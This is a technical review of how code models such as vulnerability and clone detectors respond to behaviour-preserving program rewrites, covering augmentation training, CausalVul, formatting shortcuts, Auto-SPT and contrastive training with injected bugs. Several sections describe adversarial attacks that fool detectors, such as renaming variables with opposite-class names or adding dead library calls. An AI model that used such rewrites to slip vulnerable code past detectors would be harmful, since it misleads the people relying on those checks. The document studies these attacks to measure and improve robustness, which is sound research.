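Let $f_0$ be the model trained on original code and $f_k$ the model trained on code changed by transformation $k$. Let $D$ be the original test set, $D_j$ the test set changed by transformation $j$, and $S$ a model's score. The reported effect of mismatched training is

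$$S(f_k, D_j) - S(f_0, D) = \big[S(f_k, D_j) - S(f_k, D)\big] + \big[S(f_k, D) - S(f_0, D)\big].$$

The first bracket is the trained model's sensitivity to the new transformation. The second is the change in its standard accuracy from training, which is unrelated to transfer. In a made-up example, the untreated model scores 66.0 on original code and 63.5 on transformed code, and the augmented model scores 65.3 and 62.8. The transformation lowers each model's score by 2.5 points, but the reported loss rises from 2.5 points to 3.2 because both losses are measured from the untreated model's 66.0.

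Some loss of standard accuracy is likely in this study because the augmented models never trained on code as people wrote it. Risse and Böhme replaced every training function with its transformed version.

An appendix to the study plots only the first bracket, averaged over the mismatched training transformations, and Risse and Böhme describe the results as very similar to those for untreated models. Training on one transformation therefore seems to have left the models about as sensitive to the others as before. The gains still don't transfer, but the additional loss probably reflects lower standard accuracy rather than a new weakness. Adding variants alongside the originals might avoid much of that loss.

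The matched results are also weaker evidence of invariance than they appear. Each training function occurs in only one version, so the model is never trained on the same function with and without the change. If every training function contains an added comment, a test function with an added comment resembles the training data. This familiarity may explain the 69% that matched training restored, even if the model never learned to ignore comments.

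The average drops were small, partly because several transformations had almost no effect. Adding white space, renaming and deleting comments each lowered scores by around a point or less, while adding a function and a call to it lowered them by 1.8 to 18.1 points, depending on the model. Devign has about 2,700 test functions, so a single accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.9 points, which is larger than the average extra loss of 0.7 points from mismatched training. All six models showed an extra loss on Devign, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they were tested on the same functions, so their results are not independent.

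Many of Devign's labels were also wrong. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable and found a vulnerability in only 68. They found none in 23 and couldn't decide on the other 9. They expect comparisons between models to hold anyway, but this may not apply to transfer. The best model scored 69.3% on Devign, where calling every function safe would score about 54%. A detector that has learned so little about vulnerabilities has little else to rely on when surface clues change, and a better one might transfer more. However, mismatched training also failed on VulDeePecker, where all six untreated models had F1 scores of about 87.

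Another weakness is that each score in the charts comparing all six models is the best test result from any of ten training epochs. Choosing the epoch on separate validation data would have been fairer. But taking the best test result inflates the scores for every kind of training, including mismatched training, so it can't explain why mismatched training failed.

The results for UniXcoder suggest that a model's robustness depends on the family of transformations. UniXcoder had the largest average loss on Devign, and an inserted comment hurt it much more than it hurt the other models. Yet *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* found that negated conditions and converted loops hardly affected UniXcoder, and attributed this to its contrastive pretraining. The two findings are compatible if that pretraining helped with changes to program structure but not with comments.

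### A mix of the other transformations

Risse and Böhme also left out one transformation at a time and trained on a random mix of the other nine (excluding the "random" one). For all six models, this restored part of the accuracy lost to the omitted transformation. The mix worked better than training on a single different transformation, but less well than training on the omitted one itself.

This result could mean that variety teaches models something general. Risse and Böhme had expected it for a simpler reason, that some of their transformations are similar to each other. When the test adds training code as a comment, the training mix still includes functions with another kind of added comment, and when the test renames parameters, the mix still includes renamed functions. So for many of the transformations, the test uses a new variant of a kind of change already in the training mix.

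The main experiment has the same overlap. Of its 110 mismatched pairings, 24 stay within one of the study's own types and 20 more involve the random transformation, leaving 66 that test a new type. Overlap should make transfer look better than it is, so it doesn't weaken the finding that single transformations failed to transfer, but it is a serious concern for the mix's positive result. The mix may also have reduced standard accuracy less because its training code was more varied. Risse and Böhme show the result only as a chart and don't split it by family, so it is unclear how much of the gain, if any, reached a new family.

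### Names and calls from the opposite class

Random renaming hardly affected these detectors, which might suggest that they don't rely on names. Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, found that they do. The team used the same two kinds of attack as the later ConceptCoder tests, but also tried each one separately: variable names common in the opposite class, and dead code with library calls typical of that class. These are the F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100:

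| Test functions | CodeBERT, Devign | CodeBERT, Big-Vul | UniXcoder, Devign | UniXcoder, Big-Vul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61 | 36 | 63 | 38 |
| Random names | 61 | 32 | 63 | 36 |
| Names from the opposite class | 52 | 21 | 52 | 18 |
| Random dead code | 61 | 35 | 62 | 36 |
| Dead calls from the opposite class | 52 | 10 | 34 | 11 |

In one function with a memory leak, renaming `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` to `out1`, `dst0` and `out0` lowered CodeBERT's estimated probability of a vulnerability from 95% to 23%, even though the leak was still there.

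Names like these are spurious features, which correlate with a label in the training data without being the reason for it. They make transfer harder to test, because a model can look robust to a whole family of transformations when the testers have only tried harmless instances. Risse and Böhme used random names, so the small losses they measured for renaming are weak evidence of how much damage other names could do.

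The method that Rahman, Ceka and colleagues propose, CausalVul, tries to stop the detector from using such features. It is based on a formula from causal inference:

$$P(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_m P(Y \mid x, m)\,P(m).$$

Here $Y$ is the label, $x$ the program and $m$ a set of surface features such as names. The left side is the probability of a label if someone had set the code to $x$ directly, which would break the link between programmers' habits and vulnerabilities. The right side estimates this by averaging the prediction over many values of $m$.

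In training, the classifier receives the program's final vector and a vector from an early layer, where surface features are more prominent. The early vector comes from another program with the same label and, in some versions of the method, many of the same spurious names. This encourages the classifier to draw name clues from the early vector. At test time, it combines the program's final vector with early vectors from 40 randomly chosen training programs and averages the predictions, so the name clues should largely cancel out.

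CausalVul raised UniXcoder's F1 against dead calls from 35 to as much as 57 on Devign, recovering about three quarters of the drop, but only from 9 to 14 on Big-Vul. Risse and Böhme object that nobody tested the method on transformations it wasn't built to handle. Each version was tested only against the attack it was designed for, one on variable names and the other on calls, so even the simple check of swapping the attacks was missing.

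CausalVul also helped on functions from a different dataset. It raised UniXcoder's F1 by 6 to 14 points, depending on the version of the method, when the model was trained on Big-Vul and tested on Devign. The gain was only 1 or 2 points when the model was trained on Devign and tested on Big-Vul.

The 2026 tests of ConceptCoder come closer to testing new families of transformations, because its training on concepts such as null checks uses no transformed programs. That training still raised average F1 under attack by 8 points. Rahman and colleagues found a much smaller benefit on a broader dataset that the models hadn't trained on, where average F1 rose from 47.8 to 49.1.

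### When the shortcut is formatting

A vulnerability detector can also rely on the layout of code. *Broken Promises* (Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned LineVul on Big-Vul, then changed only the formatting of the test functions, using the published styles of Chromium, Mozilla, Google and LLVM. LineVul's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on vulnerable and on safe functions, fell from 93% to between 58% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

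They tried two remedies, training LineVul either on code in one uniform format or on bare tokens separated by spaces. They also tested it on two harsher kinds of rewriting. "Uglified" code had no comments, random variable names and new formatting. "Obfuscated" code had all of these changes, plus renamed functions, unnecessary statements, extra function definitions and numbers written in unusual ways.

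| Training code for LineVul | Original functions | Four published styles | Uglified | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 57.7–59.0 | 50.4 | 52.1 |
| Uniform format | 83.6 | 67.6–68.7 | 55.8 | 57.3 |
| Bare tokens | 65.2 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 60.7 |

Training on a uniform format added about 10 points on reformatted code and about 5 on uglified and obfuscated code. The smaller gain looks like partial transfer to new families of transformations, but some of it may come from handling layout, since the uglified programs were also reformatted. Training on bare tokens did better on both uglified and obfuscated code but lost 28 points on the original functions.

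Like Risse and Böhme, Imgrund and colleagues replaced the original training code, yet their training had some effect beyond the transformation they applied. One possible reason is that uniform formatting removes a clue the detector had been using and makes it learn from something else, whereas adding a comment to every training function leaves the old clues in place. If this explanation is right, training transfers when it removes a shortcut the model depends on, and the number of transformations matters less. However, the model trained on uniformly formatted code still did 15 points better on the original functions than on reformatted ones, which doesn't fit this explanation because the model should have had no opportunity to learn from formatting.

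To summarise performance across all the variants, Imgrund and colleagues compute a "causal accuracy":

$$S_{\text{causal}} = \sum_a P(a)\,S_a,$$

where $S_a$ is the score on variant $a$, and $P(a)$ is larger when a language model finds that kind of code more likely. LineVul's causal accuracy was 58.7% after ordinary training and 67.5% after training on uniform formatting. Both figures are close to the scores on reformatted code, so the measure reveals little about the harsher changes.

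The most useful result for natural variation is on a separate dataset of Chromium and Debian functions that were not in the training set. LineVul scored 50% after ordinary training, 55% with bare tokens and 64% with uniform formatting. Although the test functions were different programs rather than people's refactorings of the training programs, a 14-point gain on code from another source is more relevant to practice than a gain on random names.

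### Wider sets of transformations

Defenders of training on variants can argue that one family of transformations is too little to learn from. A model that sees only renamed functions has no reason to ignore dead code, but one that sees dozens of unrelated rewrites might learn to rely on what a program does. Writing dozens of rewriting tools by hand takes a lot of work, so *Auto-SPT* (Google and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, December 2025) has a language model write them.

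Gemini 2.5 Pro first reads five Python programs and proposes a transformation that would work on all of them and differs from every earlier proposal. It then writes 20 candidate tools for each proposal. The framework runs each candidate on 1,000 programs and keeps the one with the highest reward:

$$R(T) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A(x_i, T(x_i))\,L(x_i, T(x_i)).$$

$A$ is 1 if the new program passes the original's unit tests and 0 otherwise. $L$ is a clone detector's rating of how different the two programs are, from 0 (certainly clones) to 1 (certainly not clones). A tool therefore scores well only if it preserves behaviour and the detector wrongly rates the two programs as non-clones.

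This produced 20 new transformations, including ones that flatten arrays, wrap code in nested functions and replace ordinary calculations with modular arithmetic. A search then combined them over ten rounds to find the variant that each detector considered least like the original. The table gives the average distance reached, with three sets of transformations:

| Clone detector | Four old types, *ReCode* tools | Four old types, generated tools | 20 new types |
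|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.93 |

The four old transformation types are variable renaming, rewritten conditions, for-to-while conversion and swapped if/else branches. A detector that copes with these can still fail almost completely on new families. Writing more tools for the old types helped the attack much less than adding new types. Five tools for each of the four old types brought CodeBERT's distance to 0.53, compared with 0.95 for 20 new types.

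*Auto-SPT* also reports that training on generated variants makes clone detectors more robust, but the training variants covered only the four old types. CodeBERT trained on variants from the *ReCode* tools became much more robust to those tools, but only slightly more robust to the generated tools for the same four types. A new implementation of a familiar type can therefore still be hard. Training on variants from the generated tools helped against both the *ReCode* and generated versions of the old types, and slightly against the 20 new types.

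So far this supports the critics more than the defenders, because better training on old families brought only a small gain on new ones. The defenders' main claim remains open because the experiment didn't include a detector trained on the wide set. The paper's formal argument doesn't settle that claim, because it concerns how much a varied set of transformations can strengthen an attack, not what a model learns from training on such a set. The new transformations are also extreme. Few programmers would replace a simple loop with a circular buffer, so failures on these transformations matter more for catching disguised copies than for everyday code search.

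*SemRep* has no fixed list of transformations, because the model generates its own rewrites and is rewarded whenever they preserve behaviour. This could cover far more transformations than any set of tools, but it makes "unseen" hard to define. A change to a loop or a comment in the test might closely resemble something the model wrote many times in training, and researchers would have to search its training attempts to check.

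### An experiment that would settle it

Python clone detection would be a good starting point because unit tests can check every variant. Researchers could sort the 20 generated transformations and the four old types into families by what they change, such as names, arithmetic, data structures or control flow. They would hold out one family at a time and train the same model on variants from one, two, four and all of the remaining families. Every model would also train on the original programs, with the same total number of examples. A control model would get repeated originals in place of the variants.

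The main result would be the share of the drop on the held-out family that training recovers, compared with the control. The researchers would also compare each model's score on transformed code with its score on the originals, to separate sensitivity to the transformations from a general loss of accuracy. The test should include random variants and the worst ones found by search, because results on random variants alone can be misleading, as the opposite-class names show. Several training runs, with the epoch chosen on validation data, would show whether differences of a point or two are real.

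If training on varied transformations teaches the model something general, the share recovered should rise steadily as more families are added. If the critics are right, it should stay close to the control's. A separate test should also remove the held-out family's close relatives from the training set. If the gain then disappears, that would also explain why Risse and Böhme's mix of transformations worked.

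For vulnerability detection in C, the variants could come from the 16 transformations that passed Hort and colleagues' checks. Hort and colleagues warn that a transformation made for one task or for whole files may not work on single functions, so each one would first need more thorough testing on the new dataset.

The last part of the experiment would use refactorings made by people. Version histories contain many commits in which a developer reorganised a function without meaning to change its behaviour, and the project's tests can help confirm that it stayed the same. Risse and Böhme extracted vulnerable functions and their patches from the histories of FFmpeg and QEMU, and a similar tool could collect functions from before and after a refactoring. The whole experiment should be practical with small encoders, since all of Risse and Böhme's experiments together took about 60 days on a single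 A100 graphics processor. A large code generator would need far more computing time.

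## What the training costs in ordinary accuracy and in sensitivity to real bugs

Names, comments and layout all carry information about ordinary code, so a model that learns to ignore them may do worse on it. Suppose one vulnerability detector relies on variable names. It is right on 90% of ordinary programs but on only 50% of renamed ones. Another detector ignores names and is right on 80% of both. If renamed programs make up a share $q$ of the inputs, the detector that relies on names scores

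$$90(1-q) + 50q = 90 - 40q,$$

which equals 80 when $q$ is a quarter. A developer who expects fewer renamed programs than that would lose accuracy by switching to the detector that ignores names.

A model trained on a mix of original and renamed programs might avoid this choice by using names only when they look informative. If it always distinguished the two kinds of program, it would score 90% on ordinary code and 80% on renamed code. Even if it mistook a tenth of each kind for the other, and those programs were no harder than the rest, it would score 89% and 77%. That would beat both simpler detectors whenever renamed programs made up between about 4% and 75% of the inputs.

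This only works if the model can recognise uninformative names. A name like `uoWIfiQc` or `v0` is easy to spot, but an attacker can rename `hosts` to `sanitized`, which looks informative. To resist that attack, the model has to rely less on all names, including accurate ones. The model also has to learn what accurate names mean, which it can't do if every program in its training set has random names.

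Jia and colleagues cite theoretical work on image classifiers, according to which robustness always conflicts with accuracy. They point out that this argument mostly concerns supervised learning on images, and they try to improve both robustness and accuracy for code.

### Fine-tuning on reworded prompts

The most systematic measurements of the training's drawbacks come from *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, which a team at Polytechnique Montréal published in February 2026. The team used five base models, all several generations old: CodeGen-2B, StarCoder with 1 and 3 billion parameters, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, and CodeLlama-7B. It counted CodeLlama-7B twice, at two levels of numerical precision, and fine-tuned each of the resulting six models separately on 33 training sets, which gave 198 versions.

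One training set held 30,087 unaltered pairs of instructions and answers. The other 32 varied three things:

- the type of change, which could be to characters (typos, swapped letters, altered capitals), words (synonyms, different endings) or sentences (translation into another language and back, changes of tense)
- the share of altered examples, from 10% to 100%
- the size of the training set, from a quarter to three times the original

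The tests used 161 problems from HumanEval and 427 from MBPP, with and without similar changes, and measured pass@1, the chance that the model's answer passes the unit tests.

The team reports that fine-tuning on altered prompts, compared with fine-tuning on unaltered data, usually cut the relative drop by about 4 to 6 percentage points and lowered pass@1 on the original prompts by about 1 to 3 points. The table gives the HumanEval results for training and testing on a mixture of all the changes. Each cell lists the result for ordinary fine-tuning first and for fine-tuning on altered prompts second.

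| Model | Original prompts | Altered prompts | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 1B | 21.3 → 20.2 | 17.9 → 17.7 | 16.0 → 12.4 |
| StarCoder 3B | 25.3 → 24.3 | 23.6 → 23.8 | 6.7 → 2.1 |
| CodeGen 2B | 13.8 → 14.2 | 14.3 → 14.7 | −3.6 → −3.5 |
| CodeLlama 7B, 32-bit | 35.4 → 33.0 | 25.4 → 29.3 | 28.2 → 11.2 |
| CodeLlama 7B, 16-bit | 37.9 → 37.5 | 31.3 → 33.0 | 17.4 → 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 51.5 → 50.0 | 45.2 → 42.4 | 12.2 → 15.2 |
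| Average | 30.9 → 29.9 | 26.3 → 26.8 | 12.8 → 8.2 |

On average, the models lost 1.0 point on the original prompts and gained 0.5 on the altered ones. About two thirds of the narrowing of the gap between the two therefore came from doing worse on the original prompts. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest model, got worse on both.

Ordinary fine-tuning improved robustness far more. Before any fine-tuning, the models averaged 26.1% on the original prompts and 6.2% on the altered ones. Fine-tuning on unaltered examples alone raised the average on altered prompts to 26.3%.

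These differences are also small compared with the noise. One point on HumanEval is fewer than two problems. After ordinary fine-tuning, the two versions of CodeLlama differed by 5.9 points on altered prompts, although they are the same model. The team found only minor variation between random seeds, but when it tested whether the mixed training reduced the relative drop in this table, the p-value was 0.16.

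The relative drop can be misleading, as it was for StarCoder 1B. Training on word-level changes cut the model's relative drop on such changes from 13.6% to 3.5%, but it then solved 16.5% of the altered problems, compared with 18.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. The relative drop shrank because accuracy on the original prompts fell by 4.2 points. Training on sentence-level changes lowered that accuracy by only 0.6 points.

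The best share of altered examples was 50% to 70%. In that range, pass@1 on original prompts fell by less than 5%, and the relative drop shrank by up to 20 percentage points. With 90% or more, robustness improved further but ordinary accuracy suffered. Doubling the training set helped four of the six models without much effect on their ordinary accuracy, but tripling it didn't help most models further.

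These changes all affect the English instructions and leave the code alone, because the structure of the training data ruled out changing function or variable names. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about semantics-preserving transformations of code.

### Which methods cost accuracy?

Most work on transformed programs reports standard accuracy before and after training. This table lists one result per method, ordered from the largest loss to the largest gain. The measures differ, so the direction of each change is more comparable than its size. "Extra training" means the treated model trained on more data or for more steps than the baseline.

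| Method | Model and task | Standard accuracy | Change | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, adversarial examples | Transformer, Java comments | 44.6 → 34.1 | −10.5 | yes |
| Imgrund and colleagues, uniform format | LineVul, vulnerabilities | 93.1 → 83.6 | −9.5 | no |
| Yefet and colleagues, adversarial training | code2vec, method names | 100 → 95.0 | −5.0 | yes |
| Bielik and Vechev, full method | graph Transformer, types | 89.3 → 86.6 | −2.7 | yes |
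| *CodeFort*, full method | CodeGen 6B, completion | 47.3 → 45.5 | −1.7 | yes |
| Montréal team, altered prompts | average of six, completion | 30.9 → 29.9 | −1.0 | no |
| He and colleagues, invariant pretraining | average of four encoders, clones | 78.0 → 79.6 | +1.6 | yes |
| *SemRep* | QwQ-32B, editing | 53.7 → 57.4 | +3.7 | no |
| SPACE | CodeBERT, defects | 62.1 → 66.0 | +3.9 | yes |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues, gradient-chosen | seq2seq, method names | 33.3 → 39.1 | +5.8 | yes |
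| ContraBERT | CodeBERT, clones | 84.3 → 90.5 | +6.2 | yes |
| *ObscuraCoder* | 2.8B generator, completion | 16.7 → 23.6 | +6.9 | no |
| Qi and colleagues, augmentation | CodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 66.8 → 75.5 | +8.7 | yes |
| CLAWSAT | seq2seq, Python summaries | 33.3 → 42.1 | +8.8 | yes |
| ProCURE | average of four generators, completion | 49.4 → 63.4 | +14.0 | yes |

Neither the task nor the size of the model accounts for whether accuracy fell or rose. Accuracy at predicting method names fell in some cases and rose in others, although code2vec's test was set up so that its score could only fall. The largest model, QwQ-32B, gained accuracy, and so did several encoders with about 125 million parameters.

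The model's initial quality seems to matter more. Within a single study, weaker models usually gain more. Invariant pretraining raised standard accuracy in clone detection by an average of 3.0 points for CodeBERT and 2.5 for GraphCodeBERT, but by only 0.3 and 0.5 for the two ContraBERT encoders, which had already had contrastive training. Qi and colleagues' augmentation and Bielik and Vechev's full method also helped the weaker models more. Some of this pattern may be due to chance, since a baseline that happened to train badly has more room to improve.

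Extra training can hide a loss of accuracy. The CodeGen 6B and Montréal models scored 1.2 and 3.8 points higher than the same models before any fine-tuning. Their results count as losses only because both teams also fine-tuned a version on unaltered data, and that version scored higher still. Most of the gains in the table lack such a control, so some of them might shrink or turn into losses if the baseline were trained for equally long on ordinary programs. *ObscuraCoder* and *SemRep* matched the amount of training and still reported gains, so robustness training doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

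Accuracy losses are most clearly linked to removing the original programs from training. Imgrund and colleagues replaced all of the originals, as did the Montréal team in the runs listed here. Code2vec also lost more accuracy when its last pass used only adversarial variants than when it trained on them together with the originals. The invented example gives reason to expect this, since a model needs ordinary programs to learn when names are worth using. Zhou and colleagues' network is an exception, because it was trained with the originals and still lost more than any other model in the table.

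### Ignoring edits that matter

A model can also become too invariant and ignore edits that do change what a program does. Here is a conditional from a monitoring script, with an equivalent rewrite and a bug:

```python
# original
if is_up(host):
    log(host)
else:
    alert(host)

# equivalent: condition negated, branches swapped
if not is_up(host):
    alert(host)
else:
    log(host)

# bug: condition negated, branches left alone
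if not is_up(host):
    log(host)
else:
    alert(host)
```

An encoder trained on pairs like the first two should learn that the two changes cancel out. But it can match the pairs more easily by ignoring both the word `not` and the order of the branches, and then it also treats the buggy version as equivalent. Renaming allows a similar shortcut. The encoder should learn that consistent renaming doesn't matter, but if it ignores names altogether, it can't distinguish `copy(source, target)` from `copy(target, source)`.

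Ordinary contrastive learning does little to prevent this because its negative examples are mostly unrelated programs. An encoder can distinguish this script from a sorting function, for example, without relying on the word `not`.

Robust accuracy doesn't expose the problem either, since every transformed test program is supposed to behave like its original. The usual clone-detection benchmarks don't expose it for a different reason. In POJ-104 and CodeNet, a match is any solution to the same exercise, and the wrong answers are solutions to other exercises, so an encoder that recognised only which exercise a program was for would get a perfect score.

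### Near-copies with bugs as negatives

An obvious remedy is to make negatives that look almost the same as the original but behave differently. *Towards Learning (Dis)-Similarity of Source Code from Program Contrasts* (2022) does this with a method called DISCO. For each function, DISCO makes a positive by renaming variables and functions and reordering independent statements, and a negative by injecting a small security bug.

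Ding, Pujar and colleagues (2023), in *CONCORD*, extended the idea. Their positives also include converted loops, swapped branches, dead code and rewritten statements. Their rules for negatives cover seven kinds of bug:

- a wrong comparison or arithmetic operator
- a wrong data type
- a wrong or uninitialised variable
- a wrong value, such as `true` for `false`
- a null or uninitialised pointer
- a missing safety check
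- wrong arguments in a function call

In the while-loop version of `ping_all`, for example, changing `<` to `<=` makes the function read past the end of the list and crash.

With $s$ for cosine similarity, $z$ for the original's vector, and $z_n^+$ and $z_n^-$ for the vectors of the equivalent and buggy copies of the $n$-th program in the batch, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(s(z, z^+)/\tau)}{\sum_n \big[\exp(s(z, z_n^+)/\tau) + \exp(s(z, z_n^-)/\tau)\big]}.$$

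The temperature $\tau$ is 0.05. Suppose `ping_all` has a similarity of 0.8 to its renamed version and 0.2 to an unrelated program. With only these two candidates, the loss is practically zero, so training barely changes the encoder. If the buggy version with `<=` is added at a similarity of 0.95, its exponential is $e^{3} \approx 20$ times as large as the renamed version's. The renamed version then gets less than 5% of the probability, and the loss rises to 3.05. Training now pushes `ping_all` away from the buggy version and hardly at all from the unrelated program.

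The labels can be wrong here too, because removing a redundant check or changing a data type may have no effect on a particular program. The loss then separates two programs that behave the same. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee every altered copy misbehaves, but they want the model to be sensitive to unexpected changes because these are likely to introduce flaws.

### Injected bugs and real ones

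Ding and colleagues tested how often encoders confuse bugs with harmless rewrites. They took 10,000 functions that CONCORD had not trained on and made one equivalent and one buggy copy of each. They used each encoder, without fine-tuning, to find the program most similar to each original among all 20,000 copies. The table shows how often this was its equivalent copy, its buggy copy or an unrelated program.

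| Encoder | Equivalent copy | Buggy copy | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 12.1% | 85.8% | 2.1% |
| CodeBERT with CONCORD training | 97.1% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 9.2% | 87.4% | 3.4% |
| GraphCodeBERT with CONCORD training | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Encoders without CONCORD's training evidently judge similarity by how much text two programs share, since a buggy copy differs from its original by only a few tokens. The training almost completely reversed the result, but the same tool made the copies for training and testing. An encoder could therefore have learned to recognise the tool's typical edits, such as setting a pointer to null, without learning how bugs affect behaviour in general.

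Another experiment gives some evidence against that explanation. Ding and colleagues trained their model on DISCO's equivalent and buggy copies and tested it on CONCORD's. The model chose the buggy copy only 3.7% of the time, so its sensitivity to bugs carried over to a different tool. However, overlapping teams built the two tools, so the bugs may be similar. The model's invariance carried over much less well. It chose the equivalent copy 64.4% of the time and an unrelated program 31.8% of the time, compared with 95.7% and 2.1% when trained on CONCORD's own copies.

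The gains on bugs that people actually made were much smaller. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders on three datasets of C and C++ functions:

| Encoder | REVEAL, F1 | D2A, accuracy | Devign, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 47.3 | 59.2 | 63.4 |
| DISCO, retrained | 47.2 | 60.2 | 64.2 |
| CONCORD, from scratch | 48.6 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| CodeBERT with CONCORD training | 48.7 | 61.5 | 64.6 |

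D2A has only 619 test functions, so a difference of 2 points there could easily be due to chance. DISCO and CONCORD roughly matched or beat CodeBERT after pretraining on less than a tenth as much code. CONCORD had a clear advantage on clone detection, scoring 91.5 on POJ-104, compared with 82.7 for CodeBERT and 82.5 for DISCO.

The buggy negatives may not have caused even these small gains in bug detection. Ding and colleagues also trained a version of CONCORD without rewritten programs or injected bugs. It used SimCSE, which gets its positives by running the same program through the encoder twice with random parts of the network switched off. This version scored 48.6 on REVEAL, 61.3 on D2A and 63.6 on Devign, all within a point of the full method. Removing a separate pretraining task, predicting each token's place in the syntax tree, made more difference on D2A, lowering accuracy to 60.0.

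That comparison removes the equivalent and buggy copies together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the buggy ones. DISCO's own experiments isolate it by comparing training on equivalent copies alone with training on both kinds. Adding the buggy copies helped on REVEAL but not on Devign. On POJ-104, training the model only to restore hidden tokens worked better than either method.

Several things could explain why sensitivity to injected bugs helps so little with real ones. An encoder can place a function and its buggy copy far apart without encoding which one is buggy, and a bug detector needs that information. Real flaws may also depend on code outside the function, and many of Devign's labels are wrong. Risse and Böhme tested six detectors on vulnerable functions and their patches, and the detectors did worse than guessing. This suggests that real patches would be a harder and more relevant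 test for CONCORD than its own injected bugs.

Large general-purpose models may be less prone to both errors. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B could detect refactorings that stopped a program from compiling or changed its behaviour. GPT-5.4 was effective at this over repeated attempts. The accuracy of both models changed little when the programs were rewritten further in ways meant to preserve behaviour. The same may not hold for an encoder, because it has to compress each version of the code into a vector separately, whereas a model that judges a refactoring can compare the two versions line by line.
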